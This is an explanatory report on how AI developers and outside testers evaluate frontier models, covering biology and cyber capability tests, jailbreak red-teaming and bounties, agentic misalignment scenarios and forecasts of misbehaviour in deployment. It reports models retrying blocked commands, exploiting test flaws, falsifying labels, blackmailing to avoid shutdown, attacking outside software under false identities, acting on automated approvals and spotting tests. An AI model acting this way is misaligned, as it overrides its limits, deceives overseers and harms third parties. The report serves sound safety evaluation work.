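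In a separate exercise, run with the firm Frontier Design Group, five biologists with doctorates each spent 16 hours working with a language model expert to plan how to protect a crop against an imagined engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a plant disease specialist and three did not. If a model can substitute for scarce expertise, the generalist teams should do about as well as the specialist teams. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five teams, these results are at most suggestive.

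Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews new system cards in his newsletter, quotes the results. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours, or two eight-hour working days, without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier.

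The plans scored poorly for feasibility, with no report so far rated higher than 3 out of 10. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2, such as citing research that was only loosely relevant and exaggerating the novelty of small variations on existing work. It concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details matter. Anthropic had found similar weaknesses in Mythos 5.1, which rarely had original ideas, accepted whatever framing the user supplied, sometimes misreported published findings, and produced plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff. It therefore judged that neither model had reached CB-2.

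This is a reasonable reading of the threshold as worded. A team that gets a fast research assistant with poor judgement still needs an expert. But the evidence is weaker than the figures make it look, because participants were guessing what they could have done without the model, and there was no comparison group to test those guesses. The wording also leaves out speed. A model that cuts weeks of work to days lets the same people make more attempts, which raises the expected harm. Anthropic's testers also used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and the company acknowledges that this version's weaknesses may have been worse than the released model's.

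Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, but he wants to know what result would have changed it. Anthropic does not say what feasibility score or number of days saved would lead it to declare CB-2 reached. He doubts that this method would give advance warning of the model that makes the real difference. His complaint is fair, although a numerical limit would be unreliable while graders disagree as much as the chemists did. A developer could at least write down, before the exercise, which findings would meet the threshold.

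### Cyber attacks in a simulated network

Testing is easier in cybersecurity because the model can do the actual work on a computer and a program can check whether it succeeded. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one such test, in which a model looks for 1,829 previously published software flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them. Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page.

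However, an attacker has to do more than find one flaw. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether a model can carry out a sequence of steps in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. One of them, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The model has to complete 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network, and the Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Testers record how many steps the model completes, so they can see progress even in models that never finish.

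In April 2026 the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 finished in two of ten attempts. In May the Institute reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten. That checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second range, based on an industrial control system.

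Ten attempts are too few to distinguish three successes from two, and even the rise from three to six could be luck. The long chain also magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 32 steps are equally hard and independent. A model that fails 3.7% of the time at each step would finish in about 30% of attempts, and one that fails 1.6% of the time would finish in about 60%. For the same reason, a model can go from never finishing to finishing often within months, without any sudden change in its skill.

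The Institute's simulated network is easier to attack than a defended one because it has no security staff looking for intruders, little of the software that would detect or block them, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The designers also made sure that the attack could be completed, whereas a real network may have no route to the attacker's goal. A real attacker may also get only one try before the defenders notice. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

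Those differences don't make the results unrealistic. Many real organisations are small and weakly defended, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's real systems during the July 2026 evaluation. A Mozilla engineer also told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 found flaws in the Firefox browser at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1, although earlier Claude models had already helped to remove many of them. Mozilla was using the model to repair its browser, which shows why developers hesitate to block such work entirely.

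Cyber tests, like the biology tests, are becoming less informative. Mowshowitz describes one of Anthropic's standard benchmarks as essentially saturated, meaning that models score close to the maximum. On another, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, but some of the rest have no solution, so the highest possible score is unknown. Results are also hard to compare across companies. Anthropic lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% on a test of long attack scenarios and a specialised OpenAI model at 61%, but notes that each company's score comes from a different set of tasks.

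Anthropic's higher cyber threshold requires a model to run whole operations by itself, develop new methods of attack and adapt to keep its access. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.2 has not reached it. Tests on a cyber range without defenders provide little evidence either way, because the model never has to adapt to anyone. Mowshowitz again asks which result would have changed Anthropic's mind.

### Whether the safeguards hold

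Releasing a model that could give dangerous help depends on keeping that help from people who would misuse it. Developers use refusals, filters and account controls in layers. In Fable 5.2, blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, both older models, so the user still gets an answer. For its strongest models, Anthropic also lists intelligence about attackers, ways to respond quickly when a safeguard fails, and a reward programme for people who report weaknesses.

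Testers check whether the safeguards cover the right requests and whether they are robust. Coverage is easier to test. Testers send plainly harmful, borderline and harmless requests, and count how many of each get through. Robust safeguards still work when skilled people try to get past them, and testers can measure this only by having such people try.

The results of a misuse test can depend on which safeguards are switched on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that customers' requests pass through. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate security work but refused malicious requests least often. More therefore depends on the additional safeguards, and a single failure there would do more harm. The results don't show that the product is less safe, because those safeguards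 may stop requests that the model would accept.

In expert red-teaming, specialists usually have a fixed amount of time to find a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which works for almost any request on a subject. The UK AI Security Institute found one in GPT‑5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work, and it worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from confirming that the final version worked. Fixes made just before a launch may therefore be released with little outside checking.

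A search that finds no jailbreaks is harder to interpret. Suppose that experts search for 200 hours without success and that jailbreaks turn up at a steady average rate. By a statistical rule of thumb, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below three per 200 hours, so finding a jailbreak could still take as little as 67 hours on average. After a wide release, a thousand curious people could put in that much time in an afternoon, though most would be less skilled than the testers. The number of hours and the testers' skill are therefore as important as the result, and a system card that omits them gives readers little basis for judging the result.

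A bounty avoids the time limit by paying outsiders for the weaknesses they find. For GPT‑5.5, OpenAI set up a programme for researchers to submit universal jailbreaks (Mowshowitz, *GPT 5.5*, 2026). The company chose participants through invitations and applications. Bounties draw on more people and ideas than a hired team, and they can continue after release. Receiving few reports is reassuring only if the reward is large enough for skilled people to spend time looking, and someone who intends to misuse a weakness, or could sell it for more, has no reason to report it.

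People find jailbreaks in almost every model, so developers need to grade them by severity. A jailbreak that occasionally gets a vague answer matters less than one that reliably gets detailed help with many dangerous tasks and is easy to copy. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, its term for the most serious kind, in either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. That claim is narrower and more believable than a claim that nobody can get past the safeguards.

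The simplest way to make a filter harder to beat is to have it block more, but this mainly affects innocent users. For example, if 100 out of a million conversations were malicious, a filter that caught 95% of those and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would stop 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. More than 99% of the blocked conversations would be harmless. Even a very accurate filter has this problem when malicious users are rare, and the people it blocks most often are likely to be biologists and security engineers whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

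Anthropic nevertheless chose to block more requests for a time. It gave Fable 5.1's cyber filters a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and accepted that they would stop some harmless and borderline requests. It did the same for Opus 5.5, describing the margin as temporary. With such a margin, the filter starts blocking well short of requests that would do real damage, so a user has to mislead it by a lot to get anything dangerous. Fable 5.1 will still look for flaws in source code for any user, even though this could be misused, because programmers need it to fix their own software.

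The company has since been reducing the number of blocks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it had already cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. This could be true if the filters have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the drop in blocks alone can't show it, because a more lenient filter would also block fewer requests. To check the claim, outsiders would need to see how long skilled testers took to get past each version.

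Account controls need their own tests, because they depend on people and procedures as much as on software, and red-teaming the model does not cover them. Anthropic vets organisations before giving them Mythos, and by default it keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for that model, in which most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8 and Anthropic plans to give verified professionals broader access. A developer that loosens its filters for vetted customers relies on the vetting to prevent misuse that the filters were meant to block. Testers should therefore check whether an unsuitable applicant could get approval, whether an unauthorised person could gain control of an approved account, and how soon anyone would notice.

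### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then retrain the model, so measuring how well the released version resists misuse would be of little use. The developer has to assess how dangerous the model could become if someone with skill, money and time modified it.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models, in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous an adversary could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace and colleagues, describes the work. The researchers acted as a well-equipped adversary and trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They then ran OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities on the result and compared it with other models.

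Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was then available only through the company's own services. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with models that anyone could already download, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not greatly extend what those models could do. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to release the models.

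The study is stronger evidence than an ordinary test of a downloadable model because OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than almost any likely attacker. Its result still depends on what the researchers thought to try in 2025, and better training methods have appeared since.

The comparison with o3 is more valuable than the comparison with models people can already download, because OpenAI had rated o3 against a fixed level of danger. A model that adds little to the downloadable ones may still belong to a group that is dangerous together. However, the o3 comparison is only as good as OpenAI's rating, which was based on the same kinds of test.

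## Scenarios in which the model acts against its instructions

Misuse tests assume that someone wants to cause harm, but an agent can also do damage when its user wants something ordinary, such as a repaired program or an updated customer list, if it goes further than the user allowed. To test for this, developers give the model a job, some tools and a simulated workplace, then add a temptation or a conflict. The task may be impossible, or a forbidden shortcut may give the right result. The model may lack the authority to do what the job seems to require, or it may read in the company's email that a newer model is about to replace it. Nobody asks the model to misbehave, and a well-made scenario leaves it an acceptable option, even if that is only to stop and report that it couldn't finish.

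### One test from start to finish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on Auto-review, a safety feature of Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex agents normally work inside a sandbox, and a second model reviews certain commands before an agent can run them outside it. If the second model classifies a command as unsafe, it blocks the command and returns an explanation, along with an instruction not to try anything substantially similar.

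The test begins just after such a refusal. The model has an office task to complete and has received a message that its intended action is not allowed. OpenAI counts it as a pass if the model stops or looks for a safer way to finish, and as a failure if it sends nearly the same command again or exploits a flaw in the test's Auto-review setup. Starting at the refusal saves testers from waiting for an agent to run into one, which might take many hours of ordinary work.

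Grading requires some judgement, because a program can easily detect a repeated command but not a differently worded command that does the same thing. Developers therefore usually have another model check the record of each run against written rules. For runs that pass, OpenAI also has an older model, GPT‑5.4 Thinking, read the tested model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) for signs that it behaved well only because it had noticed the supervision.

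GPT‑5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, failed in 5% of runs when set to reason at maximum length. It nearly always failed by retrying a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited the faulty set-up. Astra did neither in any run. OpenAI wrote the test after finishing Astra's training, so Astra can't have learned the answers from it.

Models do not behave the same way every time, so testers have to run each scenario repeatedly, and they need many runs to catch rare failures. If a model exploits the fault in 0.3% of runs, a tester who stops after 100 runs has a 74% chance of never seeing it happen (0.997¹⁰⁰). The tester would need about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

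Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used enough runs to detect rare misbehavior when it examined Astra before release. In one scenario, the model had to label data for a simulated research project. GPT‑5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 (0.17%), so a test of only 100 runs would probably have missed the behavior. Apollo also ran a version in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels.

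### Two experiments from 2025

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers. Each model managed a fictional company's email and had a harmless business goal. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT‑4.1 in 80%. The researchers had deliberately closed off most of the model's other options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

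Developers have since replaced those models several times, and the scenario is now so well known that a good result on it would mean little. The behaviour that worries developers most has also changed. OpenAI now attributes misbehaviour in coding work mainly to overeagerness, along with a tendency to assume that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Such a model may bypass access controls to finish its task rather than to preserve itself. Newer scenarios therefore tend to include access restrictions and a deadline instead of a threat to the model.

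The other experiment tested whether training could remove the misbehaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 and o4‑mini to reason through written principles against covert action, such as withholding or distorting information that the user needs. Across 26 kinds of scenario not used in the training, the share of runs in which the model acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4‑mini.

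Those are large reductions, but after the training the models also remarked more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the change. This doubt has grown since. Apollo found that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples. For this reason, and because it had only three days to test the model, Apollo doesn't consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

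### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

Critics can fairly question how relevant these scenarios are to real work. Office assistants rarely learn of an affair and their own dismissal from the same inbox. A model trained on a vast amount of fiction may recognise the scenario as the start of a thriller and continue the story. Testers also tend to keep adjusting a scenario until something goes wrong. OpenAI acknowledges doing this with a test in which an agent on a browsing task comes across a message board full of improper suggestions, such as disclosing private information. GPT‑5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs, but that figure clearly does not show how often it would do so for a customer.

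The usual reply is that unlikely situations become common when a model does enough work. Suppose that customers give a model 50 million tasks a day (an invented number), and that in one in a million the task is impossible, the model has a way around its instructions, and no one is monitoring it. The model would face that situation 50 times a day, while a human employee might never face it in a career.

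This reply is stronger now that the basic situation has occurred. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in an incident centred on very difficult hacking puzzles. Before then, a scenario in which agents stuck on such a puzzle attack an outside company might have looked far-fetched. Other models have since gone outside their permitted bounds on real systems during tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

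The objection is right about the rates, though, because a percentage from hand-picked conditions is not a forecast. Developers shouldn't present a low one as a forecast either. Comparing two versions of a scenario is usually more useful, because the artificial parts are the same in both. Apollo's two versions of the labelling task show that Astra was more careful when it had read why accuracy mattered, which is useful to know even if no customer ever asks for that task.

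Scenarios written from incident records still miss kinds of failure nobody has seen, and the Institute considers spotting those an urgent, unsolved problem, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

### Letting models write the scenarios

Automated auditing is one attempt to search more widely. A person briefly describes a concern, such as that an agent might delete a colleague's files to meet a deadline, and lists the behaviours to look for. One model, the auditor, turns the description into a full scenario by inventing the company, colleagues and files, playing the user, and making up what the tools return. The model under test works through the scenario as if it were a real job. The auditor can change its approach as it goes, perhaps by making the user more impatient or a shortcut easier to find. A third model then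 reads the transcript and scores it for each behaviour on the list.

Testers get transcripts to read and scores that they can average over many scenarios and compare between models. Petri, a tool that Anthropic published in 2025, made the method widely available, and the UK Institute uses its own version. Anthropic calls its automated behavioural audit its most comprehensive alignment test. The audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), more than any human team could write and act out for every new model.

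An average over thousands of scenarios can hide differences that matter to customers. In Anthropic's audit, Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse and accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't check somewhat more readily than Opus 5. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or falsely claim that it had finished a task. A company might therefore prefer it to Opus 5 for an agent that must stay within written rules, but not for one that deals with strangers.

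The method can fail if the auditor invents an inconsistent world, such as one where a file exists in one step and is gone by the next, because the tested model may behave differently when the scenario seems unreal. It is also hard for the grader to judge whether the model exceeded its authority if the auditor never made clear what the user had allowed. The Institute partly avoids this problem in its cyber tests by defining each task's scope and rules and counting breaches of them as cheating. Its staff also read transcripts to check that cheating has not inflated the scores.

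Graders also miss problems. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that a grader reading a model's written reasoning cannot catch reasoning that the model never writes down. It adds that the graders come largely from the same model family as the model they grade, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. If both models treat using a password found in a settings file as normal, the audit will not flag it. The critique claims only that Anthropic states some verdicts more confidently than its methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Adding graders from another developer would help, as would having people read a random sample of transcripts that passed.

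Graders looking for rare misbehaviour can raise mostly false alarms, just as filters looking for rare malicious users do. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of honest transcripts would produce about 100 false alarms in Apollo's 10,000 runs, compared with 17 real cases. OpenAI's monitor for coding work is an extreme example. Its highest severity level is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, and that level has only ever been triggered by mistake or by synthetic examples made to test the monitor. Planting synthetic examples also lets a developer measure how much known misbehaviour the grader finds.

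### What the newest system cards report

OpenAI's card for GPT‑6 Astra gives the most detailed results. Nearly all of them compare the model with GPT‑5.6 Sol, and OpenAI ran most of the tests without the released product's safeguards.

| What the model does in the test | GPT‑5.6 Sol | GPT‑6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get around a refusal by Auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for a way around a warning or an access limit | 64% | 19% |
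| Attacks a forbidden shortcut during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in office work, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Causes an unwanted outcome in office work, with a confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra did better in every row, but some of its failures matter much more than others. The warnings in the second row mostly concern low-stakes situations, so 19% is less alarming than it looks, but it still means that Astra often tried to work around restrictions.

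The hacking row comes from a test that OpenAI devised after the Hugging Face incident. The company took some of the hardest problems in an academic hacking benchmark and put a second copy of each answer in a part of the test system that the model wasn't supposed to attack. Reaching this copy was hard, but easier than solving the problem. OpenAI trains its models against cheating in general but didn't build training exercises around this trap, so Astra's clean record is some evidence that the general training carried over to a new situation. Astra solved the assigned problem honestly in only 1.3% of runs, so it nearly always accepted failure, which is the right result for an agent that can't solve the problem by permitted means.

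OpenAI warns that the test has only two planted targets, in unusually difficult tasks, and that a rate of zero doesn't show that Astra would stay within every limit elsewhere. OpenAI added much of this caution when it revised the card six days after the release.

The office tests are probably closest to what customers do. Astra worked with email, web browsing, project management and sales software, under ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The default confirmation policy requires the model to stop and ask for approval before certain actions, such as purchases. It more than halved Sol's failures but barely changed Astra's, which suggests that Astra had already learned most of what the policy covers. With the policy in place, Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests and disclosed data it shouldn't have in 4.5%. These scenarios were adversarial,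 so the rates in real use should be lower, but a business considering giving an agent its payment details would still learn more from these two figures than from the zeros.

The card also reports an external test by the UK Institute, which had Astra help with AI safety research in a simulated AI company to see whether it would secretly sabotage the work. The institute found no sabotage and very few refusals to help.

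Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, has the best scores of any model so far on the company's behavioural audit. It found the model much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given. Anthropic had also made the tests harder by adding longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. However, the company runs the audit itself and defines what counts as good behaviour. Its announcement mentions METR's pre-release testing, but METR (2026) examined how much Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

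Anthropic also uses the audit to help argue that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. In its August 2026 risk report, it divides this argument into eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm unnoticed. Another, supported partly by the alignment tests, is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Other claims concern the controls that would limit the harm if the tests had missed something. The argument sensibly doesn't depend on the tests alone, since Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

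Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. According to Mowshowitz, it found that the model had stronger covert capabilities than its predecessors, and that this weakened the support for two of the other claims, though not enough to change the conclusion. Anthropic thinks its conclusions had more support than they needed. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the rating. He likes that the company presents each model as a set of changes from the last, but fears it will dismiss each small change and keep repeating the original argument after it has stopped being convincing. The worry is reasonable, because a claim that models can't hide much gets weaker as models become more skilled, however well they behave in tests. As with its biology thresholds, Anthropic could help by stating in advance what would make the argument fail.

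### GPT‑6 Astra in the Institute's simulation

The UK Institute also tested Astra in a scenario that produced a much more troubling result. The scenario was based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Astra had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. Other models simulated the response to everything Astra did, so it could not reach an actual network or person.

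The Institute looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software that the target relies on. Nobody had requested one, and the software's maintainers had nothing to do with the challenge. In results the Institute published on 28 September 2026, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT‑5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT‑5.5 never did, Help Net Security reports. Astra sometimes used false identities to deceive the simulated developers in the process.

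OpenAI's card, published more than three weeks earlier, gives a lower figure of 12% (60 of 499 runs) from the Institute's work. Neither the card nor Help Net Security explains the difference. The Institute was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the two figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting.

In the 499 runs, the instructions didn't say whether the internet was in or out of bounds. When the Institute changed them to rule it out more explicitly, the behaviour fell to 2 of 500 runs. Most of the attacks therefore seem to have happened because Astra treated internet use as allowed when the instructions didn't rule it out. This is a serious fault in an agent, since no user can list everything that is forbidden, and a model shouldn't need to be told not to attack strangers' software. But it is a different fault from defying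 a clear order, and Help Net Security's headline, that the model attacked "despite being told not to", fits only the 2 runs in which Astra did that.

According to the card, Astra tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions in 81% of cases. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 27% of cases it went ahead on the basis of such replies alone. It sometimes noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT‑5.5 never asked for permission. Astra had evidently learned that it should ask, but not that it needed a real answer. An automated reply telling an unattended agent to proceed may therefore be worse than no reply.

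These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In OpenAI's trap, Sol attacked a forbidden target in more than half the runs and Astra never did. The Institute's simulation also combined a very hard hacking task with a way around it, but there Astra did worse than Sol by a factor of more than four. Skill may explain some of the reversal, because the Institute's headline figure counts completed attacks, and a weaker model could try and fail. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the Institute also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than Sol. The forbidden target was also part of the test equipment in OpenAI's test but on the internet in the Institute's, and Astra may have learned to leave test equipment alone without learning to avoid forbidden targets in general. Two reasonable tests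 of the same temptation ranked the models in opposite orders, so no single scenario can establish which of them is safer.

The 29.2% figure applies only when an agent has a very hard security task, apparent access to the internet and unclear limits, so it can't be taken as the chance that the released version of Astra will attack somebody. In the invented example of 50 such situations a day, that rate would mean about 15 attacks. The 0.4% rate measured with clearer instructions would mean one every five days. The Institute had also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, so fewer attacks would get through in public use. How many fewer depends on how well the filters work, which this test did not measure.

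The Institute says the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have noticed the simulation. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in them. The results would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only when it was rightly sure that nobody could be hurt. The Institute isn't ready to assume this, because in earlier incidents other developers' models decided that parts of a real environment were simulated and then did real damage.

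The result does show that Astra's training had not removed the tendency, and that OpenAI depends on its filters, sandboxes and monitoring to contain it. This matters most in capability tests, which developers and outside testers often run with the filters off, so the people running those tests have the most reason to accept the 29.2% figure without discounting it.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes OpenAI's newer model, GPT‑6.2 Astra, as faster and cheaper at breaking into a simulated company network than GPT‑6 Astra. Nobody can infer from GPT‑6 Astra's results how the newer model would behave in the Institute's scenario, just as Sol's 6.3% would have been a poor guide to GPT‑6 Astra's behavior.

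## Ordinary use: estimating how often a model will misbehave

A test designed to provoke a failure can't show how often customers will run into it. OpenAI keeps a collection of "challenging prompts", real requests that led its earlier models to misbehave. GPT‑5.1 gave harassing answers to 29.4% of the relevant prompts, but in ordinary use about 0.07% of its replies were harassing. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report these figures in the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

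Developers cannot convert a model's failure rate on hard prompts into its failure rate in real use, because the relationship between the two changes from model to model. Between GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, hateful answers to the hard prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, but in real use they only halved. GPT‑5.4 passed every hard prompt about non-violent crime, yet it helped with such crimes in about 11 of every 100,000 real replies.

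Developers want to know how often a model misbehaves in real use, or the prevalence, because even a mild fault does a lot of damage if it happens often enough. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o because the model flattered users in everyday conversations, without any attacker provoking it.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues estimate how often a model will misbehave using a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of recent conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed. They discard everything after one of the user's messages in each conversation, then have the new model write the next reply. For example, if a user had sent GPT‑5.2 three messages about a tax form, GPT‑5.4 would receive the same exchange up to the third message and answer it.

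An automated auditor then reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add anything important to their list and finalize the instructions a grader model will use to decide whether a reply counts as each kind. The share of replies the grader flags is their forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

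This last step sets the method apart from most pre-release tests, because the developer makes a prediction that could be wrong. Testers also don't have to imagine every situation in advance, since users have already supplied them. Because the conversations are real, the new model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

OpenAI sampled conversations only from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, software built on its models, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which some people probably choose for subjects they want to keep private. The forecasts may therefore be less accurate for some of the most sensitive conversations.

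### How good the forecasts were

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT‑5, GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT‑5.4, they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about work the model hadn't done. They registered their first forecasts before the model's release in March, then improved the method and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the real results. For the earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

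The simplest thing to forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. Both methods could address 13 cases in which a fault's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%), a large lead that rests on few cases. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the scores couldn't show a change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

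Forecasting the actual rate is harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real figure, but some were much further out. These are some of the results for GPT‑5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| What the model does | GPT‑5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT‑5.4 | GPT‑5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents results from its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Complies with requests about violent harm or related crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
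| Gives unsafe help with suicide or self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encourages harmful dependence on itself | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| States as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method can be useful, but it can also fail badly. With the forecast in the first row, a developer would have known before releasing GPT‑5.4 that users would get invented tool results three times as often. The forecast in the last row was about 21 times too low.

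Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that GPT‑5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT‑5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but the researchers had chosen in advance a score that gives common faults more weight, so the misses on untrue statements and fake searches outweighed the success on tool results. The simulation had compared more favorably until the researchers found that they had recorded GPT‑5.2's rate of untrue statements as 74 instead of 267.7.

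The old rate is a strong baseline because many rates barely change between similar models. The simulation beat the old rate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The method therefore helps most when a rate has changed substantially, though a developer won't know beforehand which rates will. It would be sensible to treat a large forecast change as a reason to investigate, but not to treat a forecast of no change as proof that nothing is wrong.

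### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users' requests have changed or because the test set-up differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT‑5.4 answer again in real conversations that users had had with it. Because the requests were real, any difference from the real rate of misbehavior, apart from chance, had to come from the set-up. They also compared these answers with GPT‑5.4's answers in users' old conversations with GPT‑5.2, which showed how much the change in conversations mattered.

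The set-up caused most of the largest errors, including the one for fake searches. If it had matched the real product perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies through a different software pipeline from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. That makes the poor forecasts less discouraging, but only new forecasts can show whether the fix worked.

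Real rates also change while a model is in use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions after release. A single forecast will therefore be wrong in some weeks however good the method is, though using the most recent conversations would probably help.

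The evidence that the method can find new faults is weaker. A new fault, pretending to search, appeared with GPT‑5.1. The researchers showed that their auditor would have discovered it before release, but they ran that check afterwards and only on this one, fairly common fault.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat is much easier than replaying an agent's work. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on the state of files and services at the time. The developer usually can't recreate all of that state, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

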